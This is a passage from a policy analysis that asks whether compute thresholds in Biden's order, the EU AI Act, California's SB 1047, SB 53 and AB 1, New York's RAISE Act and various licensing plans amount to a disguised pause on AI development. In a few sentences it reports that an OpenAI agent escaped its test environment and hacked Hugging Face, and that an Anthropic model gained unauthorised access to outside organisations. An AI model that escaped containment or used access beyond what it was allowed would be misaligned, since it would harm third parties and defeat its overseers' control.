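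A RAND spokesperson said it had contributed initial recommendations for some provisions. Sella Nevo, who directed a research centre at RAND, told VentureBeat that Politico had written in a "conspiratorial tone" about ordinary work, since RAND had given policymakers research and analysis for decades. He said that his centre had no direct part in the order, and that the order's provisions on securing model weights repeated commitments AI companies had made to the White House months earlier.

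The money is partly on the public record. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* lists a gift of $10.5 million in October 2023, for Matheny to spend as he chose. He divided it among several projects, including a technology policy training programme, RAND's graduate school and a centre for China studies. Biden signed the order the same month, so the gift probably didn't pay for much of the drafting. But Open Philanthropy had made an earlier grant in April, and a think tank may try to please a donor it hopes will give again.

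All this is good evidence that RAND influenced the order, but much weaker evidence of a hidden aim. RAND and its critics agree that it contributed to the order and disagree about how much. Cruz himself noted that Alstott had made six policy recommendations to a Senate subcommittee in September 2023, and claimed that all six ended up in the order. If so, RAND had argued for these policies in public a month before Biden adopted them. Alstott and Matheny could still have had private reasons for wanting them, but nothing in these accounts of Politico's article shows that either man wanted training to stop. Matheny was also a trustee of a body that selects part of Anthropic's board. That stake in how a leading developer was run is at least as consistent with wanting to make frontier AI safer as with wanting to halt it.

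Cruz, one of the order's fiercest critics, did accuse the administration of setting out to discourage AI innovation. But after looking at RAND's role and funding, he alleged that the administration's hidden purpose was to control online speech and protect established AI companies.

### The European presumption of systemic risk

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples, including chemical and biological incidents, loss of control and cyberattacks. Under Article 51, a model falls into this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes this of any model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train.

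The presumption shifts the burden of proof to the provider (the Act's word for the company that develops or supplies the model), so the Commission doesn't have to show that a model above the line is dangerous. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the line, or of learning that it will. With the notification, it can argue that its model's specific characteristics make it an exception that poses no systemic risk. A company that used 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model far behind the leaders might argue this. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply, and the company can ask for a reassessment six months after a formal designation. As Caputo notes, the Commission can also decide that a model below 10^25 FLOP belongs in the class.

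Providers of these models must:

- test them, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents
- protect the models and the computers that hold them from attack

These duties come on top of the documentation and copyright rules for all general-purpose models. They are more demanding than those in Biden's order because a provider has to reduce risks as well as disclose them, but it doesn't have to prove that a model is harmless.

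Most of the relevant companies show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. The code's safety chapter comes closest to a stop on development. Companies that sign it promise to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. A company that kept this promise might have to halt a project. But each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and companies can refuse to sign, as Meta has done.

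The Commission can change the 10^25 figure through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. As training runs grow, the Commission has at least as much reason to raise the threshold as to lower it, because if the threshold stayed the same, its staff would have to supervise models that are no longer among the most advanced.

Negotiators agreed on the European threshold in December 2023, after France, Germany and Italy had resisted binding rules for general-purpose AI models. The compromise included a threshold that only a few models crossed. The Future of Life Institute, which had lobbied for the Act to cover general-purpose AI, wanted a pause, but it had called for one openly in a letter that March. The governments and members of parliament who wrote the law had not adopted that goal, and several of the governments wanted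 less regulation than they got.

### What the Commission can do to a model

For the first year, the Commission could only work with companies informally. Since 2 August 2026 it has had formal powers, which *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes as a sequence. The Commission's AI Office can first demand documents. If those are insufficient, it can evaluate the model, with access to source code if necessary. If it finds a breach of the rules or a serious systemic risk, it can require the provider to comply or to reduce the risk. In the most extreme case, it can restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

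The Commission can therefore remove a model from the European market, so the Act is more than a disclosure law. This power differs from a pause in two ways. It is a response to a problem with a particular model, so developers don't need approval before they start training. It also restricts supply only in Europe, so a company that had to withdraw a model could still sell it elsewhere and train its successor. Losing European customers would leave the company less money for the next training run, which might slow it somewhat. The Commission can also demand that a developer reduce risks, and it might try to use that power against a training project, though this would be much more aggressive than any use it has announced.

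It is less clear whether the Act covers models that a company never releases to the public. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that it may. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises a similar question about models that escape from a test environment. If the Act does cover these models, the Commission could ask about them much earlier in their development, though this would not by itself forbid them.

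The Commission has started enforcement gently. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (European Commission) describes technical discussions with companies as its "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where discussion isn't enough. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). No training run has to wait for the unit's approval, so a staff shortage mainly means the Commission will examine fewer models.

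The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their safety duties. In September, after several incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents.

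In October, the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed that the office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) explains that an OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies had volunteered documents, but the office found them insufficient. By early December, even these incidents had led to no publicly known order to withdraw a model.

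### Did development slow?

Development has continued past Europe's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The number of models above it has kept growing, and developers have not held their training runs just below it. GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Google's Gemini Ultra were among the first models above the threshold, all in 2023. By about the middle of 2025, Epoch AI had identified 33, roughly thirty of which had appeared in the previous year and a half. The largest known training run has since used fifty times the threshold.

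| Date | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | At least 3 | None known | Public estimates |
| Mid-2025 | 33 | At least 1 | Epoch AI's count; public estimates |
| End of 2026 | No figure | 10 | Epoch AI's projection from May 2025 |
| End of 2028 | 103–306 | 81 (median) | Forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* |

The first two rows are probably undercounts, because they leave out models that companies have not announced. They are also estimates, because many developers don't disclose their training compute and Epoch AI then infers it from benchmark scores. The last two rows are forecasts rather than evidence of what happened, and the forecasters already knew about the European rules when they made them in spring 2025. Some more recent evidence of growth comes from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, which reported in November 2026 that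 compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year.

A rule could also delay releases without reducing the number of models. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11% reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, compared with 7% for Britain, which has no equivalent of the AI Act. The paper tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases it found to regulation, mainly data protection law, and found "no strong evidence" that the AI Act had caused any. In the most prominent case, in 2024, Europeans waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, then the highest-ranked model. The duties tied to the 10^25 threshold did not apply until more than a year later.

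The study also found no publicly released model that companies had delayed or withheld from Europe in the first five months of 2026. This evidence is useful, but it covers only ten months in which the duties applied, all before the Commission could enforce them. Companies may become more cautious now that they face fines.

The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) linked the AI Act to a delay in an OpenAI product, and *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) lists the Act among the laws that companies most often cite. The duties tied to the 10^25 threshold weren't yet in force in 2024, so they can't have directly caused that delay, though other parts of the Act might have worried OpenAI. The companies' own explanations also call for some caution, because many European policymakers suspect that companies slow their releases to make a political point, according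 to CEPA, a think tank. No developer is publicly known to have cancelled a training run because of the US order or the AI Act.

Governments can take frontier models off the market without a compute threshold. As GovAI notes, US export controls led Anthropic to pull two of its most advanced models in 2026. Their withdrawal affected access to frontier AI more than anything the Commission has done under the 10^25 rule.

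Continued growth is therefore strong evidence that these reporting rules didn't halt AI. It can't rule out a small delay, because nobody knows how fast companies would have moved without the rules. If paperwork delayed every training run by two weeks while frontier compute grew fivefold a year, the largest run on any given date would be about 6% smaller than without the delay. Epoch AI's estimates are far too rough to detect a difference that small, but it isn't what critics mean by a disguised pause.

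Growth is much weaker evidence of what the drafters wanted. It would have been the same whether they secretly hoped to slow AI and got only a reporting rule, or just wanted to know about large training runs. Their choices are somewhat better evidence. Biden's advisers set the main threshold at about five times the compute of the largest known model and gave the Commerce Department no power to refuse a training run, while the European negotiators let companies contest the presumption. These would be odd choices for people trying to halt AI soon, but less odd for people who planned to seek stricter rules later, so the drafters' longer-term aims have to be judged from what they said and wrote.

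## California's SB 1047 and the laws that followed it

California's SB 1047 is a harder case than Biden's order or the EU AI Act, because its first version barred developers from starting to train a large model if certain risks remained. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists twelve versions of it between February and September 2024. By the time Newsom vetoed it, legislators had removed the clause about training and much else that critics had attacked.

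### The bill in February and in August

The first version of SB 1047 is the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), and the last is its *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which the Assembly passed by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9. Both versions covered "critical harms", chiefly mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes that an AI model commits on its own.

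| Provision | Introduced, February 2024 | Passed, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations "in 2024" | More than 10^26 operations, costing over $100 million |
| Models below the threshold | Covered if likely to perform about as well | Exempt, apart from some heavily fine-tuned versions of covered models |
| Duty before training | Decide whether it is possible to rule out hazardous capabilities; if not, take a list of precautions | Secure the model, write and follow a safety plan, take reasonable care |
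| Bar on starting to train | Yes, if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains | None |
| Bar on release | "Refrain" if an unreasonable risk remains | Flat prohibition if there is an unreasonable risk, extended to most internal use |
| False safety statements | Perjury | No perjury clause |
| Shutdown duty | Be able to stop the model, its copies and its derivatives | Be able to stop training, and any models the developer controls |
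| Penalties | Up to 10% of development cost, then 30%, with no need to show harm | Up to 10% of computing cost, then 30%, after harm or an imminent risk |
| Who could change the threshold | The legislature | A state agency for the compute figure, the legislature for the $100 million |

### Which models the bill covered

Wiener explained the choice of 10^26 as the threshold in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for legislators. The largest existing models had probably used about a tenth as much compute. Safety tests of those models had found warning signs but no hazardous capabilities, so Wiener thought it prudent to start testing with the next generation.

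The February bill also covered any model likely to perform about as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. This kept companies from escaping the rule by training more efficiently, but it also tied the law to a level of ability that gets cheaper to reach every year. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, Epoch AI's best guess, a developer in 2027 would need only 10^23 operations to match such a model. Heim and Koessler estimate that a 10^26 run cost $70 million in 2024. At that price per operation, the 2027 run would cost about $70,000. If efficiency improves threefold a year instead, it would cost about $2.6 million, which many startups could still afford.

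Critics who expected the rule to spread to small firms were therefore right about this version. Some of those firms could easily have avoided it, though, because a developer could declare a model safe if it performed worse on every relevant benchmark than one already declared safe. The Senate committee thought this performance test was unclear and asked who would decide which benchmarks counted.

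By June, legislators had dropped this test and added the cost condition, which had the opposite effect. On Heim and Koessler's figure, $100 million would have paid for about 1.4 × 10^26 operations in 2024. If computing prices then fell by 30% a year, the same money would pay for about 4 × 10^26 operations three years later, and the law would no longer cover training runs smaller than that.

The August version let a state agency change the compute figure every year, with the approval of a nine-member board that had seats for the AI industry and open-source developers. A critic looking for a hidden pause should worry about a power like this. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, wrote that the final draft had no updating mechanism apart from an inflation adjustment, but the passed text contains this one.

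The agency couldn't change the $100 million cost condition, though, so lowering the compute threshold would have added almost no newly trained models. For example, if the agency had lowered the threshold to 10^25 operations, a training run of that size would still have been outside the law because it would have cost only about $7 million. Raising the threshold, however, could have exempted models. The agency had slightly more room to extend coverage to fine-tuned models, for which the cost condition was $10 million.

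### The catch-22 argument

The California Chamber of Commerce, on behalf of a coalition of trade associations, made the most serious argument that SB 1047 was a ban in practice. It argued that nobody could lawfully train a model under the bill because of a "perpetual catch-22": developers had to establish before training that a model would not have hazardous capabilities, but they could not test the model until it existed.

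It is true that nobody can test a model before training it. But the February bill did not make a "positive safety determination" a condition of training. It required a developer to decide whether it could make one. Suppose a company planned a run of 2 × 10^26 operations and could not rule out hazardous capabilities in advance. It would have had to:

1. Protect the model against theft and misuse, build a way to shut it down, follow official guidance and industry best practice, and write a safety protocol with specific tests.
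2. Refrain from training if there was still an unreasonable risk that someone, or the model itself, could use its hazardous capabilities to cause critical harm.
3. Otherwise train the model, then test it.
4. Certify the model as safe if the tests supported this. If they didn't, the company could still release it with safeguards, unless an unreasonable risk remained.

In the protocol, a company could give reasonable assurance that its safeguards would prevent a dangerous model from causing critical harm, rather than promise that the model itself was harmless.

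The Senate Judiciary Committee made much the same reply in April 2024. It even expected that most developers would be unable to make the determination before training, but said they could still go ahead if they took the precautions. This was a little too reassuring, because it left out the duty to refrain from training if an unreasonable risk remained, which the committee had listed in its own summary of the bill.

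That duty is the best evidence in any version of SB 1047 that the bill could stop development. It applied only under certain conditions, and the developer would have been the first to judge whether they were met. No agency had to approve a training run. The attorney general could sue a company that went ahead, but a court could grant an injunction only for harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The duty also applied only to unreasonable risks, so a company that kept its model on secure machines with few users would have had a decent argument for continuing to train it. A cautious company might still have delayed a run because its lawyers could not say what a court would find unreasonable. If a model was suspected of being able to escape its developer's control, the clause might have stopped the project.

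The bill could also have halted development through binding guidance. Its February text required developers to implement all "covered guidance", including guidance from a new Frontier Model Division inside the state government. A hostile division could have demanded tests that nobody knew how to pass, though nothing suggests that Wiener planned to use it this way. Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, complained in a letter quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory that the bill would "rely on standards that do not exist".

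Legislators narrowed both routes in stages. A later draft of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* made the safety determination an optional "limited duty exemption". To qualify, a developer only had to give "reasonable assurance" that the model lacked hazardous capabilities, and no longer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of them.

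In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) proposed abolishing the exemption. The committee quoted the Chamber's catch-22 and agreed that it made little sense to assess a model before it existed. Its amendments also removed the bar on starting to train, and required developers to "consider" guidance that the earlier version would have made them implement. Every developer of a covered model would have to take precautions without having to predict the results of its own training run.

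The August version required developers to take "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence law, under which a court asks what a careful developer would have done. Under the bill, courts would also have considered how a company's safety plan compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models. A company whose precautions matched or exceeded those of its best rivals would have had a good defence even if its model later proved dangerous. Some developers could very likely have met this standard, since the conduct of careful developers helps to define it.

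Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) criticised opponents who kept claiming that the bill required developers to "prove" or "guarantee" safety. Caltech researchers had called that degree of confidence "virtually impossible". When they wrote, the bill already stated that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". Brookings thought the change from reasonable assurance to reasonable care probably meant less rigorous safety work and more legal certainty.

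The August text of the bill kept some power to stop a project. If a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, its developer could train and evaluate it but could not release it or use it for most other purposes. A laboratory that used such a model to write code for its successor would have been in breach. The text made penalties, but not injunctions, conditional on harm that was imminent or had already happened. Brookings missed this distinction when it reported that the attorney general could now sue only in those circumstances. The Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) more accurately said that a court could order a developer to fix a serious weakness before any harm occurred. Such an order might have halted one company's project, but it would not have stopped a competitor that took reasonable care.

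The shutdown duty caused even more alarm. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that a "kill switch" would destroy open-source AI, because a developer can't switch off copies that other people have downloaded. The June amendments limited the duty to derivatives under the developer's control but were ambiguous about original models, and the August text applied the same limit to those. The bill separately required cloud providers to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model, and to be able to shut down the machines involved. This would have been useful to a government that wanted to enforce a pause, but under the bill developers wrote their own conditions for shutting a model down, and no official could order a general stop.

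### What the sponsors wanted and what they gave up

Wiener described the bill as "responsible, appropriate guardrails" for the largest models. The bill also proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster to help startups and researchers take part in developing large models. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the three sponsors, wanted protection against serious risks and fairer conditions for academics and startups. Another sponsor, the youth organisation Encode Justice, spoke of "essential safeguards" for models that did not yet publicly exist. The supporters' campaign page, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, presented the bill's duties as testing and disclosure that many leading developers already carried out.

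These are public statements by people seeking votes, so they can't prove what anyone privately wanted. CalCompute is better evidence, because people who wanted to halt large training runs would have little reason to help more researchers take part in them. But CalCompute never got beyond a plan, and it depended on money the legislature had not yet provided.

The Future of Life Institute, which had publicly called for a pause a year earlier, also supported the bill. According to the Senate committee's analysis, it asked for independent audits and for a broader definition of hazardous capabilities, without the $500 million minimum. It got the audits. Neither request would have stopped a company from training a model. Both committees quoted the institute's 2023 pause letter at length, so legislators knew that some people worried about these risks wanted a moratorium.

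The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection opened its analysis with a warning from AI company employees about loss of control and possible human extinction. This counts against Chau's claim that supporters had repackaged a bill to slow AI as one about bioterrorism, because their larger fears were in the official record, whatever they emphasized elsewhere.

Opponents objected to the bill for different reasons. The Chamber of Commerce feared that liability would make AI "too risky" a business in California. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, dismissed the dangers as "speculative fiction" and thought the bill would entrench the largest developers. Y Combinator promoted the claim that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. Wiener replied that "good faith mistakes are not perjury", and Brookings noted that California prosecutors would have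 to prove that someone knowingly made a false statement. The sponsors nevertheless agreed to drop the perjury clause.

Other amendments weakened the bill more. At the request of the AI company Anthropic, they removed penalties for unsafe conduct that had not yet caused harm or an imminent risk. They also replaced the Frontier Model Division with a smaller board and adopted the weaker standard of reasonable care. But the Assembly committee tightened one provision. It worried that a duty to "refrain" from releasing a dangerous model might only require a developer to try not to, so it changed the wording to a flat prohibition.

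People who wanted SB 1047 to halt AI would have had most reason to defend the bar on training, the binding guidance and the penalties that required no proof of harm. The sponsors lost all three and kept backing the bill. The remaining rules mainly covered testing, security, auditing and release, which suits people who expected companies to keep training larger models and wanted them to do it carefully.

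This is moderate evidence about aims. Politicians accept amendments to win votes, and someone who wanted any foothold for later restrictions would have accepted these too. The timing slightly weakens that explanation for the most important change, the removal of the bar on training. A committee that strongly supported the bill made that change in June, after the Senate had passed the bill by 32 votes to 1. Chau had accused Wiener of saving concessions for August, which may fit the changes to perjury and penalties, but two months earlier Wiener had given up the clause that most resembled a pause.

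### Newsom's objection to model size

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Transformer quoted him asking whether regulation should depend on "the cost and number of computations" or on a system's actual risks. He also warned that smaller, specialised models could be as dangerous as large ones, so a law that covered only the most expensive models might give the public a false sense of security.

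Newsom's argument, which resembles Hooker's, has some force as a criticism of compute thresholds, but it gives little support to the claim that they are a disguised pause. He did worry about curtailing innovation, but he objected to the size threshold because SB 1047 would miss dangerous smaller models. If he had seen the bill mainly as a ban on frontier training, he would hardly have objected that its scope was too narrow.

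The argument also fits poorly with what the bill would have done. Training compute determined which developers had to test their models, while the ban on releasing a model depended on its risk. Newsom could reasonably reply that a small but dangerous model would never be tested. The obvious remedy is to test many more models, but that is open to Transformer's objection about the cost to startups. A year later Newsom signed a law that also used a threshold of 10^26 operations.

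### Milder laws in California and New York

That law was SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Wiener also wrote. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, including those spent on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its heavier duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. All covered developers must publish information about new frontier models, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation.

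SB 53 has no bar on training or release, no shutdown duty and no requirement for cloud providers to identify their customers. If the sponsors of SB 1047 wanted legal tools for a later pause, SB 53 gave them fewer in 2025 than SB 1047 would have. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened the law.

Legislators left room for a stronger law. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature wrote that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". A critic can fairly read this as notice of a further step, but it is poor evidence of a concealed plan because legislators put it in the law itself.

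New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. It would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. The revised law centres on published safety frameworks and incident reports, and omits the bar on deployment. Neither version requires developers to get permission to train a model.

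Between early 2024 and the end of 2025, both states ended up with milder rules than their legislators had first proposed. Any advocates who expected each bill to be a little stricter than the last were wrong, as were any critics who predicted a steady move towards a halt.

### AB 1 and the return to stricter rules

The direction changed on 7 December 2026, when Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act. Bauer-Kahan had chaired the committee that removed SB 1047's bar on training. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, summarises AB 1 as SB 53 with "embedded evaluators and actual enforcement". The bill would station outside evaluators with frontier developers, lower the threshold to 10^25 operations, and treat recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors, as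 a catastrophic risk.

Embedded evaluators would know far more about a company's work than officials who read its published reports. That would make intervention easier, but inspecting a project is different from having the power to approve it. AB 1 also has a section on emergency shutdown, which is more relevant than the 10^25 threshold for anyone looking for a concealed stop. The section's importance depends on who can order a shutdown, on what evidence and for how long.

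How much AB 1's lower threshold would tighten the law depends on how fast efficiency improves. If it improves tenfold a year, a developer at the end of 2026 can get from 10^25 operations roughly what took 10^26 a year earlier, so AB 1 would restore about the level of capability at which SB 53 applied when Newsom signed it in September 2025. If efficiency improves only threefold a year, AB 1 would extend the law to less capable models than it first covered. Either way, the threshold would match Europe's, above which development has continued.

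The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had discussed this possibility in June 2024. It thought a 10^25 model might one day be capable of critical harm, which would require changing the definition, and it mentioned the European threshold as a comparison. It also thought 10^26 models might turn out to be harmless and need no rigorous testing. Bauer-Kahan's committee had therefore published arguments for both a lower and a higher threshold more than two years before she proposed a lower one.

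AB 1 is the best evidence so far for the first-step argument. It would amend SB 53 to make it stricter, and it came only about fourteen months after Newsom signed that modest law. Encode, formerly Encode Justice, sponsored SB 1047 and now co-sponsors AB 1. Mowshowitz, a supporter, writes that AB 1 brings SB 53 "closer to what it should have been in the first place". Some advocates wanted more than they got in 2025 and are now seeking it, so the AI companies that opposed SB 53 as the start of a slippery slope have some reason to feel vindicated.

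But much happened between the two bills. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that Attorney General Rob Bonta is suing OpenAI for allegedly failing to secure and monitor its models during testing, which led to its agents hacking Hugging Face. Congress had still not passed a federal safety law, and AI developers were among those calling for action. Bonta and the California Department of Justice co-sponsor AB 1, the speaker of the Assembly is a co-author, and several OpenAI employees have welcomed it. According to Mowshowitz, the bill draws on recommendations from Newsom's own administration. The sponsors of SB 1047 had no such coalition, and a long-standing plan among a few advocacy groups would not explain how the one behind AB 1 formed.

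OpenAI's loss of control over its agents during testing is an obvious reason to want the outside evaluators and stronger enforcement in AB 1, but a weak reason to lower the threshold, because SB 53 already applied to the company. Efficiency gains, the European precedent and some advocates' wish to cover more models better explain the lower threshold.

Both explanations are probably partly right. Advocates had wanted stricter rules since 2024 and settled for less, and the incidents of 2026 gave them new allies and a reason to try again. Most campaigns for regulation, including those on car safety and banking, proceed this way. AB 1 would also be a poor way to hide a pause, because on the day Bauer-Kahan introduced it, other legislators introduced SB 27, which would openly limit the pace of AI development, and SB 11, which would impose a moratorium.

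## Plans for licences and outright caps, 2023 to 2025

None of the laws described so far lets an official refuse permission for a training run. Between 2023 and 2025, several organisations published plans that would have given governments that power or forbidden large training runs altogether. A licensing plan stops development only if a regulator refuses developers permission, whereas a cap is intended to stop it. No government has adopted any of these plans, so anyone judging their effects has to work from the texts.

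### Two calls for a stop in March 2023

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute with more than 31,000 signatures, called on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and to include every key developer. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't agree quickly.

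The letter gives no compute figure and uses GPT-4 itself as the limit. It refers to systems "more powerful" than GPT-4, but the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days later, refers to "larger" models. A model smaller than GPT-4 that outperformed it would have broken the pause under the letter's wording but not under the FAQ's. A cap set at GPT-4's training compute would have been about twice the later European threshold.

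The signatories wrote that they did not want "a pause on AI development in general", and the institute added that products already on the market could stay there. But they left room for a pause much longer than six months. Developers were supposed to use the time to write safety protocols that would make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", and nobody could promise to achieve that in half a year. Critics may fairly suspect that some signatories expected a longer pause, but the letter did not hide that possibility, since its headline demand was for "at least" six months.

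The letter also gives the first-step argument some support. Its signatories asked for a pause and, in the same document, for governments to track advanced AI systems and large pools of computing power, which would help enforce a pause. They also asked for watermarks, liability for harm, public money for safety research and help with economic disruption, none of which a pause needs. Campaigners were not alone in considering limits on compute. The signatories quoted OpenAI's statement that leading developers might at some point have to agree to limit the growth of compute, and replied that the point had come.

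Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, thought the letter asked for too little. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an essay for TIME, he proposed shutting down all large computer clusters used for AI and all large training runs. Governments would set a ceiling on training compute, for which he gave no figure, and lower it over the years as training became more efficient. *Be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike*, a DatacenterDynamics article named after his proposal for enforcing the ban, quotes him as wanting the moratorium to be "indefinite and worldwide". He might have exempted AI trained only on problems in biology, but not if the exemption complicated matters.

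Yudkowsky's proposal comes much closer to a permanent halt than a fixed cap would, because its ceiling on compute would keep falling. He argued for it in a magazine with millions of readers.

### Gladstone's action plan

The US State Department commissioned Gladstone AI, a company run by the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, to write a very different plan. According to VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines*, work began in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The title page carries a notice that the contents do not reflect the department's views, so the plan is evidence of what Gladstone wanted but only weak evidence of what the government wanted.

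Harris, Harris and Beall (2024), in *Defense in Depth*, proposed that the executive branch start with one to three years of temporary safeguards, including export controls on the AI supply chain. Congress would then create a Frontier AI Systems Administration with the power to license the development and deployment of AI. Congress would also define emergency powers for fast-moving incidents that could do irreversible harm. Eventually the United States would try to put the safeguards into international law, with an international agency to check compliance.

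Harris and colleagues judge how strict a regime is by its "breakout timeline", the time somebody would need to train a model from scratch that equals the best existing one. In their example, the target is 18 months to match GPT-4 under worst-case assumptions. A regulator could turn this into a limit on computing power. Eighteen months is about 4.7 × 10^7 seconds, so reaching GPT-4's estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP in that time takes about 4.2 × 10^17 operations per second. About 1,350 A100 chips running at top speed could do this, while OpenAI reportedly used about 25,000 to train GPT-4. The plan's worst-case assumptions would presumably lead to a lower limit than this rough estimate.

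If training then became three times as efficient, the regulator would have to cut the limit to about 450 chips to preserve the 18 months. A constant breakout timeline therefore requires a falling compute limit, much like Yudkowsky's ceiling. If the limit applied only to unlicensed developers, though, the leading labs could keep training larger models as long as the agency approved them. Harris and colleagues left regulators to set the thresholds and update them as technology changed.

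Some of the plan's wording could suggest a slowdown. The temporary safeguards are supposed to "stabilize" advanced AI development, and the government would use "the time gained" to build up its oversight. "Stabilize" could easily be a euphemism for slowing down, but it could also refer to stopping theft and proliferation, since poor security at the labs and the spread of dangerous capabilities are among the plan's main concerns. Harris and colleagues also list harm to innovation and competitiveness among the reasons the problem is hard. They may plausibly have wanted a temporary slowdown, but it would take better evidence to show that they wanted a halt.

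### Permits under the Center for AI Policy's bill

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, turned the licensing idea into a model bill. In an early web page, *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), it wrote that the bill corresponded to the licensing and liability part of Gladstone's plan. The bill and the plan have agencies with almost the same name. Mowshowitz went through the bill section by section in *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived*, agreeing with most of its principles but disliking many of its details.

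Under the bill, a developer planning a training run of 10^24 FLOP, the compute threshold, would have to register its training plan, test the model every month, and stop training and report to the agency if the model scored 80% on any of several benchmarks. Reaching the threshold would not by itself require a permit. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, such a run would have cost about $700,000, so these duties would have applied to fairly small companies. Mowshowitz thought the threshold should be higher.

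Permits would depend on what a model can do. A developer would need them if a model had a capability that could pose a major security risk, or if its capabilities were at or very near the frontier. Every attempt to build the world's best model would therefore require permission, however little compute it used. The developer would need separate permits for the hardware, the training, the possession of the model's weights and the deployment, and would have to apply again after a substantial change. A grandfather clause would exempt existing systems, and makers of self-driving cars, fraud detectors and other specialised systems could use a form of less than two pages.

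The grounds for refusing a permit are broad. Three randomly chosen judges would score each application on factors such as the developer's reputation, its ability to forecast the model's capabilities and its plans for halting training if the forecasts proved wrong. The bill doesn't set a passing score, and Mowshowitz concluded that following the rules would not by itself entitle a company to a permit. The judges would have 60 days to decide, though the bill allows for the possibility that the agency may lack the capacity to meet that deadline.

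A rejected company could appeal to a board and then to the courts, and Mowshowitz complained that this gave companies too many chances. Another supporter who read the bill, Jules Robins, was pleased that a second official could challenge the agency's head for being too lenient. A company that trained a model after a refusal would risk criminal penalties, with prison terms of 10 to 25 years for the most serious offences.

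A regulator could use this system to halt frontier AI, and would probably have to do so for one group of models. The agency would have a year to define "extremely high-concern" systems and 30 months to set rules for deploying them. It would consider, among other things, whether developers had mathematical proofs that a system was robustly aligned (that it would reliably do what people intended) and whether the system was inherently unable to help with weapons of mass destruction. Mowshowitz answered "no" to nearly all of these questions for any system that powerful, and read the section as a formal way of forbidding such systems for the foreseeable future. The section sets the kind of impossible safety standard that critics thought they had found in SB 1047, but it applies only to deployment and only to a class of models that the agency has yet to define.

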